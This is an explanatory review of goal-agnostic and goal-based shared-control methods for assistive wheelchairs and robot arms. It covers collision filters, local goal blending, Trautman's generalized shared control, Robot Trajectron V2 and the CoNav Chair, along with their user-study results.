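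With rewards, the user can teach the chair a new place, such as the window, by pressing the success button on arrival. The software would probably need many trips before the values changed enough to help. Until then, the user would have to get there with an assistant trained on other destinations, unless they could switch it off.

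## Helping only with the next few metres

A wheelchair can also help without knowing where its user is going. Goal-agnostic assistance relies only on what the chair can sense nearby and the user's current command. The chair won't pull someone heading for the window towards a doorway, because it doesn't treat the doorway as a goal. The help ranges from stopping a dangerous command to doing nearly all the steering for the next 2 metres.

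### Changing only the commands that would cause a collision

The most limited form of help is a filter that intervenes only when a command would make the chair hit something. Loke and colleagues' wheelchair assistance works this way. Sinyukov and Padır noted in *A novel shared position control method for robot navigation* that the simplest filters discard the dangerous command. The user then has to find another command that works.

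A filter can also try to work out what the user meant. Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, built one for a robot arm with a sip-and-puff tube. A soft sip or puff moves the arm, and a hard one changes which movement the tube controls. People sometimes produce one when they intend the other, so the researchers first recorded each person's slips. The software then handles each command in four steps:

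1. It projects the movement a short way ahead.
2. If the gripper wouldn't hit a known object, the command goes through unchanged.
3. If it would, the software treats the command as a slip and estimates the intended one, using the person's recorded slips and the timing of their recent commands.
4. If the estimate is certain enough, the software substitutes it. Otherwise it blocks the movement.

None of these steps needs a goal or a description of the task.

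Two people with spinal cord injuries used the arm to move a cup from a shelf to a table, twice with the filter and twice without. The filter prevented every collision. Without it, the first person had two collisions and the second had 11. The filter also reduced the second person's average time from 492 to 351 seconds, though they completed only one of the two tries both with and without it. Both participants found the robot obstructive, which Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attributed to cautious safety settings. This test of a robot arm with two people shows that the method can work, but not how much it would help wheelchair users.

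### When the user wants to get close

The third step would be a problem on a wheelchair, because approaching some destinations looks like heading for a collision. The user has to bring their knees under the edge of a table to eat at it, and may need the chair right against the mattress to move to a bed. A filter that treats every collision course as a slip would prevent both.

How close the user can get depends on how the filter works. Suppose it blocks any command that would make the chair hit something within two seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, the chair stops 1 metre from the bed. A user with good joystick control can slow to 0.1 metres per second and get within 20 centimetres. But a user whose head switch gives only one speed, say 0.3 metres per second, will always stop 60 centimetres away.

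A fixed safety margin has a similar effect. One task in the SmartWheeler study was to park 20 centimetres from a table or wall, which would be impossible with a 30-centimetre margin. A designer could reduce the margin or let the user switch the filter off, but then the chair would give less protection in tight spaces. The filter could use docking-place detection to find where it is safe to drive under a table, but only for the kinds of table the detector recognises.

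A collision filter can also be wrong because the user knows something that the sensors can't detect. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a person steering a robot towards a service lift behind a crowd. The person hears another lift coming and knows the crowd will soon clear, so they steer straight ahead. The filter detects only people in the way, so it overrides the command and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where it gets caught beside the people entering the lift.

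This is a thought experiment, but a wheelchair user could easily be in the same position when somebody has just offered to step aside. The filter is still useful when the user hasn't noticed a low obstacle. Trautman objects that a designer can't write a special rule for every situation in which the user might be right.

### Choosing an opening

Opening selection gives the chair more of the steering. The chair uses its sensors to find the directions in which it can drive, the user picks one, and the chair steers that way. This suits people who can press only a single switch, because a screen can show the options one at a time and the user can press the switch when the one they want appears. A person going to the window might be offered the doorway on the left, the free space ahead and a gap beside the desk on the right, and would choose the free space ahead.

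The options come from the free space around the chair, so the method needs neither a final destination nor a list of places. But an option can still be missing. If the chair counted a direction as open only when the next 2 metres were clear, the direction of the window would disappear from the options 2 metres before the wall, while the doorway would remain an option.

Sinyukov and Padır raised two broader objections to methods in which the user chooses only the direction: the user has to stay involved until the chair arrives, and it is nearly impossible to control exactly where the chair ends up. They also described a variant that shows the user several nearby points in a 3D model, drives to the chosen one and then offers a new set. They found such step-by-step methods either slow or too coarse.

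### Steering a point 2 metres ahead

In Texas, Jiang, Warnell and Stone designed a method for situations where the user hasn't given a destination and there are no candidate goals (*Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, 2021). The user and the software choose a local goal together. The joystick moves the goal, the software adjusts it to avoid obstacles, and a planner drives the chair towards it. While the chair is going forward, the user's steering never goes directly to the motors.

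The joystick moves the goal around a circle with a radius of 2 metres, centred on the chair:

new angle of the goal = old angle + (joystick's turning rate × time) − angle the chair has turned

The angles are relative to the direction the chair is facing. Suppose the user pushes left for one second, which moves the goal at 30 degrees per second, before the chair starts to turn. The goal is now 30 degrees to the left. If the user lets go, the goal keeps its direction in the room. Once the chair has turned 30 degrees, the goal is straight ahead and the chair stops turning. One short push is therefore enough to set a new heading.

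The goal always stays 2 metres ahead, so the chair never reaches it and keeps driving until the user pulls the joystick back to brake. This saves effort on a long stretch, but a user who reaches the window and lets go of the joystick has not told the chair to stop.

Obstacles affect the goal through a small map around the chair, on which obstacles have a high cost. The software shifts the user's goal to a place with a lower cost, in a direction that combines two influences:

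direction of the shift = recent movement of the user's goal + 1.1 × push away from obstacles

The software scales the user's input and the push away from the obstacle to a length of 1 each, multiplies the push by 1.1, and adds the two. If the user moves the goal straight towards a person standing nearby, the push exceeds the input by 0.1 and the goal ends up in front of the person, which is why Jiang and colleagues chose a factor slightly above 1. If the two are at right angles, the goal shifts at about 48 degrees to the user's input, so it moves along the obstacle as well as away from it.

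The software then searches along this line, up to a maximum distance, for the place with the lowest cost. To keep the result from jumping around, it repeats the calculation for several points near the user's goal and chooses a result that is both steady and close to what the user asked for, giving steadiness ten times as much weight. About 20 times a second, the planner works out a path to the local goal and sets the chair's speed and rate of turn.

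### What the user tests found

Jiang and colleagues compared this with a version that blended commands. Its planner aimed for a point 2 metres ahead of the chair, and the software averaged the planner's command with the user's, giving the user's little weight when it seemed unsafe. Both versions had the same sensors, planner and motor control.

Twenty students drove a simulated wheelchair through a doorway with a gamepad, following a path on the floor that the software didn't know about. In the first scene, the doorway was clear, and goal blending and the other version did about equally well. In the second, two people stood near the door and the path turned sharply just in front of the doorway. Here goal blending kept the students significantly closer to the path, took less time and required less steering.

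With command blending, almost everyone failed to get through on the first try, because the software effectively discarded their turn as unsafe. Participants had to reverse 2.29 times on average, compared with 0.12 times with goal blending. These averages are possible with 17 people driving once each but not with 20, so they may leave out some drives. On average, participants agreed that goal blending was responsive and that they preferred it, and disagreed with both statements about command blending.

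The few people who reversed with goal blending had all used command blending first. They said they intervened early because they expected the assistance to fail. As in Aronson and Short's experiments, people had adapted to the assistance, and here they kept intervening early after it changed.

The test is relevant to unlisted destinations because the software had no information about where the participants were going. But the test didn't include a version that was given the destination, so it can't show whether that information would have helped. It shows that moving a local goal works better near obstacles than averaging commands, at least in a simulation with young people who were new to the system.

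A person going to the window would have difficulty at the end of the trip. Once the chair was less than 2 metres from the wall, the user's goal would be behind the wall, and the software would move the goal back into the room. The user could still approach the window, but the cost map and the planner would determine how close the chair got.

### Crossing a crowded room

Trautman considered a harder case, in which a wheelchair user wants to cross a crowded room. The chair has no map and can't work out its position because the crowd is moving, so the user can't mark a destination. The user has trouble steering safely among the people and can indicate only the next direction. The chair has to help with each part of the trip, and each choice the user makes gives it more information about where they are going.

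He argued that ordinary blending is unsuitable because it uses only one future path for the user and one for the machine. Suppose someone is standing in the way. The user steers 20 degrees to the left to go round them, but the planner steers 20 degrees to the right because that route is slightly shorter. Either route would be safe, but if the user and the planner have equal shares of control, the wheelchair averages the two directions and drives straight ahead into the person.

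Trautman's alternative, generalized shared control, considers several possible paths for the user, the machine and the people nearby, then chooses the most probable combination. In simplified form:

score of a route = how good the route is for the machine × how well it agrees with the user's command

Suppose the machine rates the route on the right at 0.55 and the one on the left at 0.45. Multiplying these ratings by each route's agreement with the user's push, 0.1 for the right and 0.8 for the left, gives scores of 0.055 and 0.36. The chair goes left, as the user wants, even though that route is slightly longer.

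This method doesn't need a final destination. Trautman also proved that it makes the best possible trade-off between the machine's objectives, such as safety, and agreement with the user. But the proof concerns a probability model of everyone's movements, and he acknowledged that nobody knows this model in advance. A poor model could still lead to a poor choice. The crowded room was a thought experiment, and he wrote only that early case studies suggested the approach might be promising.

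Engineers may also lose the advantage when they simplify the method. According to *Robot Trajectron V2*, many probabilistic approaches model what the user wants as a single bell curve centred on their current command. That leaves only one future path for the user, which was Trautman's original objection. Jiang and colleagues instead avoid averaging the two commands by sending the chair to a single local goal.

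### A system that keeps several movements in play

*Robot Trajectron V2* also accounts for several possible movements at once, but it still uses candidate goals, which its local map marks along with obstacles. Training rewarded predicted paths that reached any marked goal and penalised those that hit an obstacle.

A neural network uses this map and the robot's recent movement to predict several possible manoeuvres. Each has a probability and a range of likely velocities. The user's command then makes the manoeuvres that fit it more probable and shifts the velocity in each one:

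new velocity = predicted velocity + K × (user's command − predicted velocity)

K = variance of the prediction ÷ (variance of the prediction + variance of the user's control)

The same formula applies to headings, with each variance equal to the square of the typical error. Suppose the network predicts a turn of 30 degrees towards the doorway, while the user steers straight at the window with a typical error of 10 degrees. If the prediction has a typical error of 20 degrees, K is 0.8 and the new heading is only 6 degrees off the user's course. If the network is more confident, with a typical error of 5 degrees, K is 0.2 and the heading is 24 degrees off. In effect, 1 − K is the assistance share, so a confident wrong prediction can still override the user.

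The software generates many short sequences of movements and gives zero probability to any that would cause a collision. It carries out the first step of the best remaining sequence and then repeats the calculation. In 100 simulated runs without a user, this safety check raised the success rate from 93 to 100 percent and cut collisions from 6 percent to none.

Twenty-six people then used a keyboard to drive a simulated robot to a target among other marked goals. The researchers compared the system with unassisted control and with a version of Javdani and colleagues' averaging method that they had modified to avoid obstacles.

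| | No assistance | Averaging method | *Robot Trajectron V2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 94.6% | 94.2% | 97.3% |
| Collided | 5.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Ran out of commands | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Participants' favourite | 6 people | 1 person | 19 people |

The averaging method sometimes pulled the robot towards another goal near the target. When people had to pass through one marked goal to reach their target behind it, the method could also stop them from leaving the first goal. *Robot Trajectron V2* did this less often, but in some of its failed trials it became overconfident about a wrong goal and trapped the robot there. In other failed trials, it prevented people from taking their preferred route round an obstacle. The researchers attributed these failures to training on paths from an automatic planner instead of on the users' own driving.

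The system also helped two monkeys that controlled a virtual robot through brain implants. They reached a target behind an obstacle 71.5 percent of the time with assistance and 42 percent without. This suggests that the method can work with very noisy commands. But none of the tests used a wheelchair, and in the study with people the target was always one of the marked goals.

### A chair that needs a destination

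The CoNav Chair needs a final destination, which the user chooses on the stored map. The chair plans a route there. If the user steers on the way, the software combines the path implied by the joystick with the planned path, then searches a short way ahead for movements that follow the combined path and avoid obstacles.

The user's share of the combined path grows with the number of joystick commands in a short period. *CoNav Chair* gives this share as 1 − e^k, where k is the number of commands, but that would be negative, so the exponent was probably meant to be −k. The machine's share would then be 0.37 after one command, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three, so a user who kept steering would soon have almost full control. But if they stopped at the window on the way to another destination, the chair could resume its original route once the joystick commands ended.

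The 21 participants drove along a narrow corridor to a point 25 metres away, past eight whiteboards and two inflatable figures. Each person made two runs in each mode.

| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Rate of joystick input | 61.2% | none | 14.0% |
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Participants' favourite | 6 people | 0 people | 15 people |

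Shared control was significantly faster than manual driving and required much less steering. It also had significantly fewer collisions than autonomous driving, which averaged nearly four per run and so was easy to improve on. The difference in collisions between shared control and manual driving could be due to chance (p = 0.126).

Two features of the study also favoured shared control. Everyone drove in manual mode first and shared mode last, so they had the most practice when they used shared control. The average times exclude nine runs that ended early after a collision, five of them in shared mode. Some participants complained that the chair responded late to the joystick, which led them to overcorrect.

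### What the user gives up without a destination

The CoNav Chair's results give some idea of how much less users have to steer when the chair knows their destination. With only a collision filter, someone driving down a 50-metre corridor at 0.7 metres per second has to keep giving commands for over a minute. Jiang and colleagues' chair would continue down a straight corridor on its own, but the user would still have to steer at every junction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that their method requires fairly frequent commands. They suggested placing the local goal further away so that users could give fewer, but suspected that the chair would then respond less well to the user.

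The end of the trip is also harder. To park beside a bed or back into a lift, the chair needs a final position and a direction to face. A local goal 2 metres away provides neither, so the user has to do the most precise part of the driving. People who find exact steering difficult may need the most help here.

Sinyukov and Padır's method lets the user give the chair a destination without a list of candidate places. The software divides a map of the building into coloured regions, one for each command the user can give, and the user picks the region that contains their destination. The software then updates the probability of every point on the map with Bayes' rule and divides the map again. Meanwhile, the chair can start moving towards the point with the shortest expected distance to the destination.

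Their simulated map had 185,000 squares, each 10 centimetres wide. With four commands and no mistakes, a user could single out any square in about nine choices, because each choice leaves about a quarter of the possibilities. The user could choose the window as easily as the doorway, and an occasional error wouldn't rule the window out. Sinyukov and Padır also put the system on a real robotic wheelchair. But the system needs a map, so it wouldn't help in Trautman's crowded room, and the user has to follow the changing regions on a screen.

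None of these studies compared goal-free help with goal-based help on the same wheelchair. Jiang and colleagues compared two goal-free methods, and the CoNav Chair study compared goal-based help with manual and fully autonomous driving. The CoNav Chair's reduction in joystick input, from 61 to 14 percent, is therefore relative to manual driving. Help with only the next few metres might provide part of that reduction without requiring the user to choose a destination first.
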